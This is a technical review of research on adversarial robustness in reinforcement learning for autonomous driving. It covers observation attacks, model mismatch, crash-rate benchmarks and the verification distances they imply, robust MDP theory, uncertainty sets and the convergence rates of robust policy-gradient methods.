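# Adversarial robustness in reinforcement learning for autonomous driving: research of the 2020s

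## Why a learned driving policy can fail, and what robustness means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, receiving numerical rewards for its actions and adjusting itself to take well-rewarded actions more often. In driving, it produces a policy, usually a neural network, that maps what the vehicle observes to an action such as an acceleration. Researchers train most driving policies in simulators because a car that learns by trial and error crashes many times before it drives well. Robustness is how well a policy keeps working when conditions differ from those in training. Adversarial robustness is a stricter version, in which an adversary chooses the changes that do the most harm within a stated limit. The adversary may be a real attacker, but in most of this research it is an algorithm that simulates unlucky conditions.

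The field took its methods from work on image classifiers, where changes too small to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) traces how researchers adapted those methods to policies that choose actions. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues) sorts 86 studies, including some from after 2022.

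### Driving as a sequence of decisions

The unprotected left turn is a good running example: a car at an intersection has to pick a gap in oncoming traffic, with no signal to stop that traffic. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the manoeuvre as a test, with traffic coming from the front and the sides. There is some evidence that left turns are hard. In the simulations in *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), replacing left-turn flows with straight ones generally lowered the collision rate, though not in every arrangement of intersections.

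The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts:

- S, the set of states. A state s holds the true positions and speeds of all vehicles, the grip of the road, and whatever else bears on what happens next.
- A, the set of actions. Here an action a is a single number, the acceleration.
- P(s′ | s, a), the transition probabilities: how likely each next state s′ is when the vehicle takes action a in state s.
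- r(s, a), the reward.
- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

A real vehicle never has the full state. It has only an observation o, so the problem is strictly a partially observable MDP. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the ego vehicle (the one the policy controls) observes its own speed and heading, plus the relative distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles. Its action is an acceleration between −7.6 and 7.6 m/s². The left-turn example can use the same observation and action. The policy π then maps the observation o to an action a.

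A driving policy's reward function favours progress and penalises collisions, and the sizes of these terms need more care than they tend to get, because a poor balance can make the policy unsafe even without an adversary. In *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2026), a vehicle gains 50 for crossing, loses 300 for a collision and loses 5 for every second it takes. The paper presents these values as putting safety strictly first, but, ignoring discounting, the best possible policy under them accepts a collision risk of almost 10 per cent to save seven seconds. Going now, with collision probability q, has an expected reward of 50 − 350q, while waiting k seconds for a safe gap gives 50 − 5k, so the two are equal at q = k/70.

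Other reward designs make different trade-offs. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) subtracts 50 for a collision and adds terms throughout the drive for smoothness, safe distance and distance to the destination. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and subtract 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. Their vehicles keep driving after a crash, so a vehicle that hits another car once and still reaches the goal ends with a positive total of 0.25.

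The value of a state is the discounted reward to expect from there on under the policy:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

Xie and Liu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, work through a straight crossing with γ = 0.99 and four decisions a second. At those settings a collision ten seconds ahead weighs about two thirds as much as one now, because 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67. The same value also satisfies a recursive identity, the Bellman equation:

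V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a) + γV^π(s′) ]

Most learning algorithms work by making the two sides of the Bellman equation agree. The right side uses the transition probabilities P to weight the values of possible next states, so an error in P at one state also affects the values of all the states that lead to it.

In online learning, the policy drives, nearly always in simulation, and the algorithm learns from the results. In offline learning, the algorithm learns only from a fixed set of recorded driving and cannot test other actions. Demontis and colleagues note that offline learning avoids unsafe experiments but limits what the policy can learn beyond the recorded situations. If no recorded driver ever turned into a four-second gap, the data contain no example of what happens next. Coverage is the usual term for how well the data include the situations and actions that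 a good policy would meet.

### Four places where trouble enters

The numbers in this example of the turn are invented but plausible. The car starts from rest, accelerates at 2 m/s² and takes 4 seconds to cover the 16 m needed to clear the oncoming lane. The nearest oncoming car is 70 m away, travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), and will arrive in 5 seconds. The policy starts the turn with a one-second margin, which can be lost in four ways.

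The observation may be wrong. The sensor puts the oncoming car 70 m away, but it is 56 m away and arrives just as the turn ends. Fan and colleagues write the disturbed observation as o′ = o + δ, where δ is the disturbance. The traffic and road are the same as in training, and only the policy's input has changed.

The vehicle or the road may behave differently than in the simulator. On a slick surface, the car accelerates at 1.28 m/s² instead of the simulator's 2 m/s², so it takes 5 seconds to clear the lane. Every observation is correct, but the transition probabilities P on the road differ from those in training. This difference is called model mismatch.

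Another road user may do something unexpected. The oncoming driver sees the car pull out, speeds up at 1.75 m/s², and covers the 70 m in 4 seconds.

A policy can also fail because its training data was corrupted. Suppose a software error logged some collisions in the recorded driving as completed turns. An offline algorithm then learns that four-second gaps in traffic are safe, and the policy turns into one even on a dry road, with working sensors and other drivers obeying the law. Data corruption includes wrong states, actions, rewards and next states, whether caused by error or tampering.

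Mathematically, other drivers are part of P, just as tyre grip is. They deserve separate treatment because, unlike ice, they react to how the car drives. An oncoming driver may or may not brake when the car edges forward, and a policy that changes its driving style changes the behaviour it encounters.

Small disturbances can matter a lot in a left turn because the policy must either go or wait, and near the boundary between the two a small change in the input flips the action. Once the car is halfway across, the choice is hard to reverse. Researchers define "small" with a perturbation budget, ε. The adversary looks for the altered observation o′ that changes the policy's output most, subject to ‖o′ − o‖ ≤ ε, where o is the original observation. Under the common maximum norm, no single number in the observation may change by more than ε. Most systems rescale their inputs before the network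 receives them, so the same ε can allow different physical errors in two studies that use different scaling. If 100 m becomes the number 1, then ε = 0.05 permits an error of 5 m, and the 14 m error above needs ε = 0.14.

### What a robust policy should optimise

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return, which can favour a policy that sometimes collides. Under the earlier reward of 50 for completing the turn, −300 for a collision and −5 per second of waiting, a bold policy that waits 2 seconds on average and collides in 1 turn out of 100 has an expected return of 36.5. A patient policy that waits 6 seconds and never collides earns 20.

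A risk-sensitive objective gives extra weight to bad outcomes. A widely used version, conditional value at risk, is the mean return over a chosen worst fraction of runs. Over the worst 5 per cent, the bold policy averages −30 and the patient one 20. Over the worst 20 per cent, the bold policy is ahead again, with 22.5 against 20. Which policy ranks higher therefore depends on the fraction, which someone has to choose.

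A worst-case aim deals with a different kind of ignorance. The calculations so far took the 1 per cent for granted, but in another town, with more impatient drivers, the bold policy might collide in 6 per cent of its turns, and its expected return would drop to 19. A worst-case optimiser looks for the policy with the best return under the least favourable transition model in some set of candidates, the uncertainty set:

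max over π of min over P in the set of V^π

If the set includes the impatient town, the patient policy is the best choice. If it also includes drivers who accelerate toward every moving car, the best policy may be never to turn. This protection reduces performance even when there is no adversary or corruption, so robustness studies should report this "clean performance" alongside performance under attack.

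### Accidents and attackers

Schott and colleagues separate uncertainty in the environment, such as noise and gaps between simulator and road, from deliberate attack. A simplified case shows how much more harmful an attack can be. Suppose the score for "go" is a weighted sum of n observed numbers, with all weights the same size. An attacker can push every number by ε in the harmful direction, so the n shifts add up. Random errors of size ε mostly cancel, so the attacker typically shifts the score about √n times as much as they do. Xie and Liu describe their intersection with 20 numbers, which makes the attacker's shift about 4.5 times as large. For a camera image with a million inputs, the factor is about 1,000. Many neural networks behave roughly like a weighted sum when their inputs change only slightly.

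Good performance under random sensor noise is weak evidence that a policy can withstand an attacker with the same disturbance budget, ε. A policy protected against every disturbance within ε is also protected against accidental ones within ε, but not against accidents outside that budget. For example, a parked lorry that hides an oncoming car removes that car from the observation, which is a larger change than any small ε allows. A worst-case result also does not show how often the worst case occurs, which an insurer or a regulator would want to know.

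Attackers also differ in when they can act. Demontis and colleagues distinguish training-time attacks, which alter the data or the learning process, from test-time attacks on a finished policy. Of the four problems above, corrupted data occurs during training, and the other three occur mostly at test time.

### Why reliability is hard to learn and hard to show

Most early benchmarks in reinforcement learning came from games and robot-control tasks. Demontis and colleagues observe that driving differs from these because the vehicle acts in an open world, in real time, with a partial view and among human drivers. Xie and Liu built a crossing without human drivers, where the four other vehicles hold a constant speed and each action has exactly one outcome. A numerical optimiser with access to the whole model found a collision-free course from all 4,500 of the starting states used for validation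 and testing, so any collision by a learned policy in that setting is a failure of learning. With real drivers, the same start can end in different ways and some collisions may be unavoidable for the ego vehicle, so there is no such known solution to judge a policy against.

Unpredictable driving is hard to learn to handle, first of all because it is rare. If one oncoming driver in 10,000 speeds up at the wrong moment, then 100,000 practice turns contain about ten examples, and the algorithm adjusts the policy mainly to the other 99,990. Consistent with this, Cornelisse and colleagues found that their policy did worst on rare road layouts, notably roundabouts, and in crowded places where vehicles had to make room for one another.

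Because crashes are rare, it is also hard to demonstrate that a driving policy is reliable, and human crash rates indicate how hard. Cornelisse and colleagues cite figures for human drivers of about 800,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States and about 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco. Both figures match their sources, but they count different things.

The national figure comes from Stewart (2023), *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2021*, a report for the US road-safety agency NHTSA. It estimates 6.10 million police-reported crashes over 3,140 billion miles, or one per 515,000 miles (828,000 km). This figure counts crashes, most of which involve more than one vehicle. In *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) argue that an automated car should instead be compared with the rate at which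 individual vehicles crash. In 2022 that rate was 3.29 per million miles, or about one per 490,000 km, which is 78 per cent higher than the rate of crashes. Police records also miss many crashes. Scanlon and colleagues use an estimate that 60 per cent of damage-only crashes and 32 per cent of non-fatal injury crashes are never reported to the police. They all work for Waymo, a robotaxi company that benefits from a high human crash rate, but the correction for vehicles is simple arithmetic on public data.

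The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) studied ride-hail drivers on dense, low-speed streets in San Francisco. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) explains that national data omit less severe crashes and do not break mileage down by type of location. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* reports one crash per 15,414 miles (24,800 km), based on 5.6 million miles of driving between 2016 and 2018. Cruise, then a robotaxi operator, supported the study and developed the statistical model behind the estimate. That rate includes minor contacts, while 66 crashes carried a meaningful risk of injury, or one per 137,000 km.

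Scanlon and colleagues object that the ride-hail study has no clear threshold for what counts as a crash. Counting any damage or injury, they estimate 10.5 to 17.6 crashed vehicles per million miles in San Francisco, while the ride-hail study reports 64.9 crashes per million miles. On surface streets, police-reported crashes involve 5.86 passenger vehicles per million miles in San Francisco and 4.10 nationally, although California's database may lack some damage-only crashes. Most of the 32-fold gap between the two figures that Cornelisse and colleagues cite therefore seems to come from how a crash is defined, and much less from the difficulty of the streets.

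How far must a car drive without a crash to match such a rate? Let p be the chance of a crash in any one kilometre, and treat kilometres as independent. The chance of N kilometres with no crash is (1 − p)^N. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would be just 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so zero events in N trials give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/N, which is known as the rule of three. Lowering the bound to one crash in 800,000 km takes 3 × 800,000 = 2.4 million crash-free kilometres. The table applies the rule to the unrounded figures, with miles converted to kilometres. The row on fatal crashes uses Scanlon and colleagues' estimate of 18 vehicles per billion miles on surface streets.

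| Human benchmark | Distance per event | Crash-free distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| US, police-reported crashes, 2021 | 828,000 km | 2.5 million km |
| US, vehicles in police-reported crashes, 2022 | 490,000 km | 1.5 million km |
| San Francisco ride-hail, all crashes | 24,800 km | 74,000 km |
| San Francisco ride-hail, meaningful injury risk | 137,000 km | 410,000 km |
| US surface streets, vehicles in fatal crashes, 2022 | 89 million km | 268 million km |

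These distances are minimums. A car that is only as safe as the benchmark has a 5 per cent chance of completing the required distance without a crash, so only a much safer car is likely to pass. Scanlon and colleagues calculated the distance needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. It is 6.4 million miles (10 million km) for a system with half the human rate of police-reported crashes, and 1.45 billion miles for one with half the human rate of fatal crashes. The rule also holds only if the policy and the driving conditions stay the same. After a software change or a move to a new city, the earlier kilometres are weaker evidence of safety.

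The same rule applies to simulated trials. A policy that completes a thousand left turns without a collision could still have a collision rate of 0.3 per cent per turn. At that rate, a car that makes ten such turns a day would crash about once a month.

### Simulators and measures

Five simulators account for much of the experimental work. SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility) simulates individual vehicles across whole road networks, using rules for following, changing lanes and giving way. The much lighter highway-env offers small two-dimensional tasks such as highways, merges and intersections. CARLA renders a three-dimensional town and produces camera and lidar data, so researchers can disturb the raw sensor input. MetaDrive generates new road layouts algorithmically, which helps researchers test a policy on maps not used in its training. Waymax recreates scenes from driving data that Waymo's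 vehicles recorded.

Recorded scenes have realistic starting points, but in the common log-replay mode the other vehicles repeat their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. For example, if the ego vehicle turns left in front of an oncoming car whose driver would have braked, the replayed car drives straight into it.

Success rate usually means the share of trials in which the vehicle reaches its goal within the time limit. Collision rate, as Xie and Liu define it, is the share of trials that end in a collision. Neither is enough alone, since a car that never turns has a collision rate of zero. Definitions also vary between studies. Xie and Liu treat vehicles as points and count a collision when two come within half a metre, a distance at which the bodies of real cars would already overlap. Cornelisse and colleagues count one when the vehicles' outlines touch. Their vehicles keep driving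 after a collision, so the same vehicle can count as both a success and a collision, and their test percentages for goals reached, collisions, road departures and other failures add up to 100.7.

The unit used to count failures matters just as much. In the same test, an average of 0.44 per cent of vehicles per scene collided, but 8 to 9 per cent of scenes contained at least one failure of some kind. Comparing these rates with human driving records requires converting them into time or distance. Cornelisse and colleagues estimate that their vehicles crash roughly once every 30 minutes, or once every 20 km at an assumed speed of 40 km/h.

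## Theory: optimising a policy when the model is wrong

The robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) formalises the worst-case aim. It keeps the states, actions, rewards and discount factor of an ordinary MDP, but replaces the single transition model P with a set U of possible models, called the uncertainty set. U usually contains every model within some distance, called the radius, of a nominal model P₀, which is either the training simulator or an estimate from data. The task is to find the policy with the highest value under the worst model in U. Many papers in this field use costs instead of rewards, so their worst case is a maximum, but all formulas below use rewards.

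A policy trained only on P₀ can perform badly even when P₀ is nearly right. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Li, Lan and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which the agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a chain of k steps whose final reward is worth 1.01 after discounting. In the nominal model the chain never breaks, so the longer route is optimal. If each link fails with probability 0.01, the value of that route drops to 1.01 × 0.99^(k−1), which is 0.37 for k = 100. The paper attributes this to sparse rewards, which arrive only at the end of a long sequence. A driving reward given on reaching the destination has the same weakness. *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under the worst transitions, the policy that is optimal in the nominal model can do worse than choosing actions at random.

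### A choice of speed

The numbers in this one-step example are invented. A car approaching a crossing can keep its speed or slow down. Keeping speed earns 10 if nothing happens and −100 in a crash. Slowing earns 8 and, for the moment, never leads to a crash. If the crash probability at full speed is q, keeping speed is worth

10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q

In the simulator, q is 0.01, so keeping speed is worth 8.9 and is the better action. At q = 0.03 it is worth only 6.7, and slowing down is better. The two actions are equal at q = 2/110, or about 0.018. The robust policy therefore slows down if the uncertainty set includes a crash probability above 0.018, which is less than one percentage point above the simulator's figure. If the set includes no such probability, the robust policy is the same as the ordinary one.

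If the simulator was right, the cautious car gives up 0.9 at every crossing, and if the true probability is 0.03, it gains 1.3. Caution improves the average result over many roads only if more than about 41 per cent of them are dangerous. The worst-case objective does not take this share into account.

### Choosing the worst case state by state

On a longer drive the adversary picks a whole transition model. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (Wang, Ho and Petrik, 2022) notes that finding the best policy against this adversary is NP-hard without further assumptions, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Most of the literature avoids this by assuming (s,a)-rectangularity, which means that each state-action pair has its own set U(s, a) of possible transition distributions and that U contains every combination of choices from these sets.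 The adversary can then pick the worst distribution for each pair separately. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) makes explicit that the adversary chooses after seeing the action.

The one large minimisation then splits into many small ones, and the worst-case value V^π of a policy satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) V^π(s′) ]

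Replacing the average over actions with a maximum gives the equation for the best robust policy. An algorithm can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 230 passes cut the error to a tenth. Li, Lan and Zhao also prove that, for any policy, one fixed model in U attains all the local minima at once, so the policy's robust value equals its ordinary value under that model.

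That world can be far worse than any real one. Suppose a route has 20 crossings. The crash probability is 0.01 at 19 of them and 0.03 at the other, but nobody knows which one that is. (These rates are unrealistically high to make the arithmetic easy to follow.) The true chance of a crash on the route is 19.9 per cent. A rectangular set cannot represent the fact that only one crossing is more dangerous, so its worst case has a probability of 0.03 at all 20, which gives 45.6 per cent. The same happens with road grip. In reality, grip is low along a whole street or nowhere, but in a rectangular model the road can be slick when the car brakes and dry in the same spot when it accelerates, if that combination does the most damage.

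Under a more general condition, s-rectangularity, the adversary chooses the transitions for all actions in a state together, before it sees which action the car takes. Suppose the adversary can add a total of 0.02 to the crash probabilities of two equally good lanes. A car that always takes the left lane faces an added risk of 0.02, while one that picks a lane at random faces 0.01 on average, however the adversary divides the total. So the best policy may have to be random, as *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) notes, whereas under (s,a)-rectangularity some deterministic policy is always optimal. The s-rectangular problem remains tractable, but it still treats different states separately and would exaggerate the risk of the 20 crossings just as much.

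### Four shapes of uncertainty set

The local sets U(s, a) come in several standard shapes. Let p₀ be the nominal distribution over next states for one state and action.

- Contamination: p = (1 − R)p₀ + Rq, where q is any distribution at all. With probability R the adversary decides what happens next.
- Total variation: ½ Σ |p(s′) − p₀(s′)| ≤ ρ. The adversary may move a total probability of ρ from some outcomes to others.
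- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: Σ p(s′) ln[p(s′)/p₀(s′)] ≤ ρ. The adversary may reweight the outcomes that the nominal model already considers possible.
- Wasserstein distance: the adversary may move probability between outcomes, but it pays for each move in proportion to the distance between them, and the total cost may not exceed ρ.

Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, define the total-variation radius with the factor ½, as above, but Dong and colleagues omit it, so the same radius gives half the protection in their paper. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) notes that the contamination set with level R lies inside the total-variation set with radius R, so total variation is more pessimistic than contamination when R is the same.

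The speed example shows how much the shape of the set matters. So far the adversary could disturb only one of the two actions. Now it can disturb both with the same radius, and a crash costs 100 after either. For the Wasserstein set, we assume that a pass at full speed is 2 m from being a crash and a slow pass is 10 m from being one. The last column follows from the definitions. Its radii can't be compared between rows because they are in different units.

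| Set | What the adversary can do in the example | Radius above which slowing is better |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Cause a crash with probability R after either action | None |
| Total variation | Add ρ to the crash probability after either action | 0.45 |
| KL | Raise the crash probability at full speed; slowing stays at zero | 0.0027 |
| Wasserstein | Add ρ/2 at full speed and ρ/10 when slow | 0.020 m |

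Under contamination, keeping speed is worth 8.9(1 − R) − 100R and slowing is worth 8(1 − R) − 100R. Keeping speed has the higher value for every R below 1, because the adversary harms both actions equally. Total variation can change the choice, but only when the adversary can cause a crash in nearly half of all passes.

The KL set produces caution quickly because it magnifies dangers that the simulator already contains. Wang and colleagues give its worst case, which multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that depends on how bad the outcome is, so an outcome with a nominal probability of zero stays at zero. If the simulator has no black ice, a KL-robust policy has no protection against it, whatever the radius. The Wasserstein set can include new hazards, and under it a near miss counts as almost a crash, which is close to how a careful driver thinks. Its weakness is that the policy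 depends on how someone defines the distance between two traffic situations.

### How contamination shortens the horizon

The indifference of the contamination set also holds over long drives. The derivation below starts from the definitions above, and Wang and colleagues state the same equivalence as a proposition.

Under contamination, the worst choice of q puts all its weight on the state with the lowest value. The robust Bellman equation for the best policy becomes

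V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ(1 − R) Σₛ′ p₀(s′) V(s′) ] + γR · min V

The last term is the same for every state and action. Adding a constant to all rewards shifts all values equally and doesn't change the ranking of policies. The remaining terms form the ordinary Bellman equation of the nominal model, with discount factor γ(1 − R) in place of γ. The optimal robust policy is therefore the optimal policy in the unmodified simulator when future rewards are given less weight through this smaller discount factor.

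With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.05, the new discount factor is 0.9405. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), drops from 100 steps to about 17, or from 25 seconds to about 4 at four decisions a second. The weight of a collision ten seconds ahead, relative to an immediate one, falls from 67 per cent to 9 per cent.

Such a policy can take risks that the ordinary one refuses, because this uncertainty set makes it short-sighted rather than cautious. Suppose a manoeuvre gains a reward of 2 immediately and adds 0.05 to the probability of a crash ten seconds later, where the crash carries a penalty of 100 and driving then continues. The ordinary policy declines the manoeuvre because the expected penalty, after discounting, is 0.05 × 100 × 0.67 = 3.3, which exceeds the reward. The policy trained for robustness accepts it because it discounts the same penalty to 0.43.

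*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) derives the same smaller discount factor for problems with an absorbing failure state, and interprets it as a gain in robustness. The mathematics supports that interpretation if failures occur at a fixed rate regardless of what the car does. This is roughly true of falling trees, but not of slick bends, where the danger depends on the car's speed.

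The result also depends on R being the same everywhere. If the designer sets R at 0.02 for keeping speed and 0.01 for slowing, keeping speed is worth 6.72 in the one-step example and slowing is worth 6.92, so the car slows down. Contamination can therefore make the car cautious, but only if the designer already knows which actions are risky.

### Wang and Zou's robust policy gradient

Dynamic programming requires the nominal probabilities, but a driving simulator usually produces only samples. Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, adapted Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from samples, to robust MDPs. Because they did not know p₀, they could not rule out disturbances that would push a probability below 0 or above 1, so they optimised over a slightly larger set. Their guarantee holds if γ(1 + β) < 1, where β measures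 how far the larger set extends beyond the original. For γ = 0.99, β must be below about 0.0101. At β = 0.005 the theorem still permits an error of 98 per cent of the largest value, so it guarantees almost nothing for long horizons.

Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the parameters θ of the policy, for example the weights of a neural network, in small steps that raise the expected return. Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, present what they describe as the first such method for robust MDPs with a proof of global optimality and a convergence rate. They assume an (s,a)-rectangular contamination set, a known R and samples from the nominal model. Their optimality proofs also require finitely many states and actions.

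The first difficulty is that a change in the policy can change which state is the worst. Where two states tie for worst, the robust return can have a kink and no gradient. Wang and Zou derive a sub-gradient, which serves as a slope at such kinks and equals the true gradient almost everywhere. In rearranged form it is

∇J = [ G(start) + (γR/(1 − γ)) · G(worst) ] / (1 − γ(1 − R))

Here G(start) is the ordinary policy gradient for drives that begin at the usual starting point, computed with robust action values and the shorter discount factor. G(worst) is the same gradient for drives that begin in the worst state. With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.05, the weights are 16.8 and 83.2, so drives from the worst state get 83 per cent of the total weight. In a finite table this does not change the best policy, because that policy is best from every state. A neural network too small to drive well everywhere would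 probably favour states near the worst one.

Following a slope normally leads only to a local optimum. For policies stored as a table with one probability per state and action, Wang and Zou prove that the distance from the global optimum is at most C times a measure of the remaining slope, with

C = 1 / ((1 − γ) μ_min)

where μ_min is the smallest probability with which a training run starts in any given state. No remaining slope then means a globally optimal policy, and with suitably shrinking steps the method converges to one with probability 1. But C can be enormous. A million equally likely starting states and γ = 0.99 give C = 10⁸, so even a tiny remaining slope permits a large loss.

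That theorem gives no convergence rate, because kinks in the objective make progress hard to bound. Wang and Zou replace the minimum over states with a smooth approximation, which they make sharper as the target error ε shrinks. The smoothed method needs on the order of ε⁻³ steps to get within a small multiple of ε of the optimum, compared with ε⁻² for ordinary policy gradient. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many steps with the robust method and four times as many with the ordinary one.

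All this presumes exact gradients. The robust actor-critic replaces them with estimates. A critic learns the value of actions, and an actor, the policy, improves by using the critic's estimates. After each observed transition from s to s′, the critic moves its estimate towards

r + γ(1 − R) Q(s′, a′) + γR · min over s of V(s)

where a′ is the policy's next action. The adversary appears only in the last term, so nobody has to simulate an attack. For the tabular version, Wang and Zou bound the number of samples at order ε⁻⁷, from ε⁻³ policy updates that each need ε⁻⁴ samples for the critic. Halving the error takes 128 times as many samples, and dividing it by ten takes ten million times as many. The algorithm also has to find the worst state among all states and start simulated runs there. That is easy in a table, but in traffic it is a search problem of its own.

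The experiments are far smaller in scale than driving. Wang and Zou used randomly generated MDPs with 12 to 30 states and Taxi, a simple grid game about picking up and dropping off a passenger. The robust methods achieved better worst-case returns than their ordinary counterparts. On Taxi, the actor-critic also beat robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a second learner plays the adversary. The reported experiments do not include ordinary policy gradient with discount γ(1 − R), which would have been the natural comparison because the equivalence above turns this problem into an ordinary one with a shorter horizon.

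### Other first-order and online methods

Later in 2022, Wang and colleagues dropped the restriction to contamination. In their algorithm, Double-Loop Robust Policy Gradient, an inner loop searches for a transition model that is nearly the worst for the current policy, and an outer loop takes one gradient step to improve the policy against that model. The inner loop's permitted error shrinks during training, which saves computation early on and reduces the risk that the policy oscillates later. The outer loop needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ steps and works for any closed and bounded uncertainty set, even a non-rectangular one, provided that a solver exists for the inner problem.

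For rectangular convex sets, the paper gives an inner algorithm with its own bound of 32γS³AD²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²) steps, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the target error, and D, which is at least 1, measures how unevenly the car visits the states. With 100 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.99, D = 1 and a target error of 1 on values that can reach 100, the bound is 1.6 × 10²⁰ steps for a single policy. In experiments on small random MDPs, the error approached zero within 200 iterations of the outer loop. The theorem therefore shows that the method converges, but its bound is nearly useless for predicting computing time.

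Li, Lan and Zhao obtained much better convergence rates for (s,a)-rectangular sets. They use mirror descent, which penalises each new policy for its distance from the previous one, and increase the step size over time. With exact gradients, the number of iterations needed to reach error ε grows only with log(1/ε), so halving the error takes a fixed number of extra iterations. With gradients estimated from samples of the nominal environment, the method needs on the order of ε⁻² samples, up to logarithmic factors.

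Li, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model*, start from the problem of training an automated driver in a simulator that differs from real traffic. They treat the disturbance as the second player in a zero-sum game. Their algorithm queries the simulator equally often for every state and action, estimates a model from the samples, and passes it to a solver that they assume can find an equilibrium of the game. The algorithm uses on the order of (1 + λ)²S²AH⁴/ε² samples, where H is the number of steps in an episode and λ measures how strongly the uncertainty set changes when the nominal model changes.

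The same paper shows why querying every state can be necessary. In a small test MDP, one harmful state never occurs in the simulator but can occur with probability up to u in the disturbed world. When u exceeds 0.02, the robust choice differs from the nominal one. Two earlier robust algorithms that learned by acting in the simulator never reached the harmful state in 20,000 interactions, so they could not estimate its value and chose wrongly. The method that queried every state chose correctly at all six values of u tested. A driving policy trained in a simulator that never produces a skid can fail in the same way, because it has no estimate of how bad a skid is.

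Dong and colleagues nevertheless studied learning by acting, because simulators that answer arbitrary queries are not always available. They measured regret, the total shortfall in worst-case value over K training episodes compared with the best robust policy. To encourage exploration, the algorithm adds a bonus of order 1/√n to actions it has tried n times. For (s,a)-rectangular total-variation sets, the regret is of order SH²√(AK) up to logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero as K grows. During training the transitions come from the nominal environment, and only the evaluation is adversarial. If an adversary also picked the transitions during training, the learning problem would be NP-hard.

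The bound converts to on the order of H⁴S²A/ε² episodes. With 40 decisions (ten seconds), 10,000 states, 5 actions and a target error of 1 on a scale of 40, that is about 10¹⁵ episodes.

| Method | Uncertainty set | Information needed | Work for error ε | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zou, smoothed gradient | Contamination | Exact gradients | ε⁻³ steps | × 8 |
| Wang and Zou, actor-critic | Contamination | Samples from nominal model | ε⁻⁷ samples | × 128 |
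| Wang and colleagues | Any closed, bounded set | Solver for the worst model | ε⁻⁴ outer steps | × 16 |
| Li, Lan and Zhao, exact | (s,a)-rectangular | Exact gradients | log(1/ε) iterations | + a constant |
| Li, Lan and Zhao, sampled | (s,a)-rectangular | Samples from nominal model | ε⁻² samples | × 4 |
| Li, Ren and colleagues | General, varying smoothly with the model | Queries for any state and action | ε⁻² samples | × 4 |
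| Dong and colleagues | Total variation, both kinds of rectangularity | Episodes in nominal model | ε⁻² episodes | × 4 |

### Clean records from a different world

A developer may have recorded driving instead of a simulator. The records can be perfectly accurate and still come from the wrong place, say a dry city when the cars will run in a wet one. Robust offline learning uses such data as the nominal model and guards against a set of models around it. (Records that are themselves wrong are a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

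It may seem impossible to estimate a worst case from data in which it never occurred. For a total-variation set, an identity that Dong and colleagues use in their online algorithm resolves this. With ρ as the total-variation radius and (x)₊ meaning x if positive and 0 otherwise,

min over p of Σ p(s′)V(s′) = max over η of { η − ρ(η − min V)₊ − Σ p₀(s′)(η − V(s′))₊ }

The left side requires a search over all disturbed distributions, while the right side requires a search over only a single number η and an average over p₀, the distribution that produced the data. In the speed example, with p₀ giving a crash probability of 0.01 and ρ = 0.02, the best η is 10, and the right side is 10 − 2.2 − 1.1 = 6.7. This equals the value of keeping speed when the crash probability is 0.03, but computing it requires no data from roads with that probability.

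Zhong and Ye list five studies from 2021 to 2024 on learning robust policies from offline data, including one by Panaganti and colleagues (2022). Dong and colleagues report that several offline methods need on the order of ε⁻² samples, the same order as with a simulator. These rates assume that the data have good coverage, because the identity still requires good estimates of p₀ for every action the algorithm considers and of the worst state's value.

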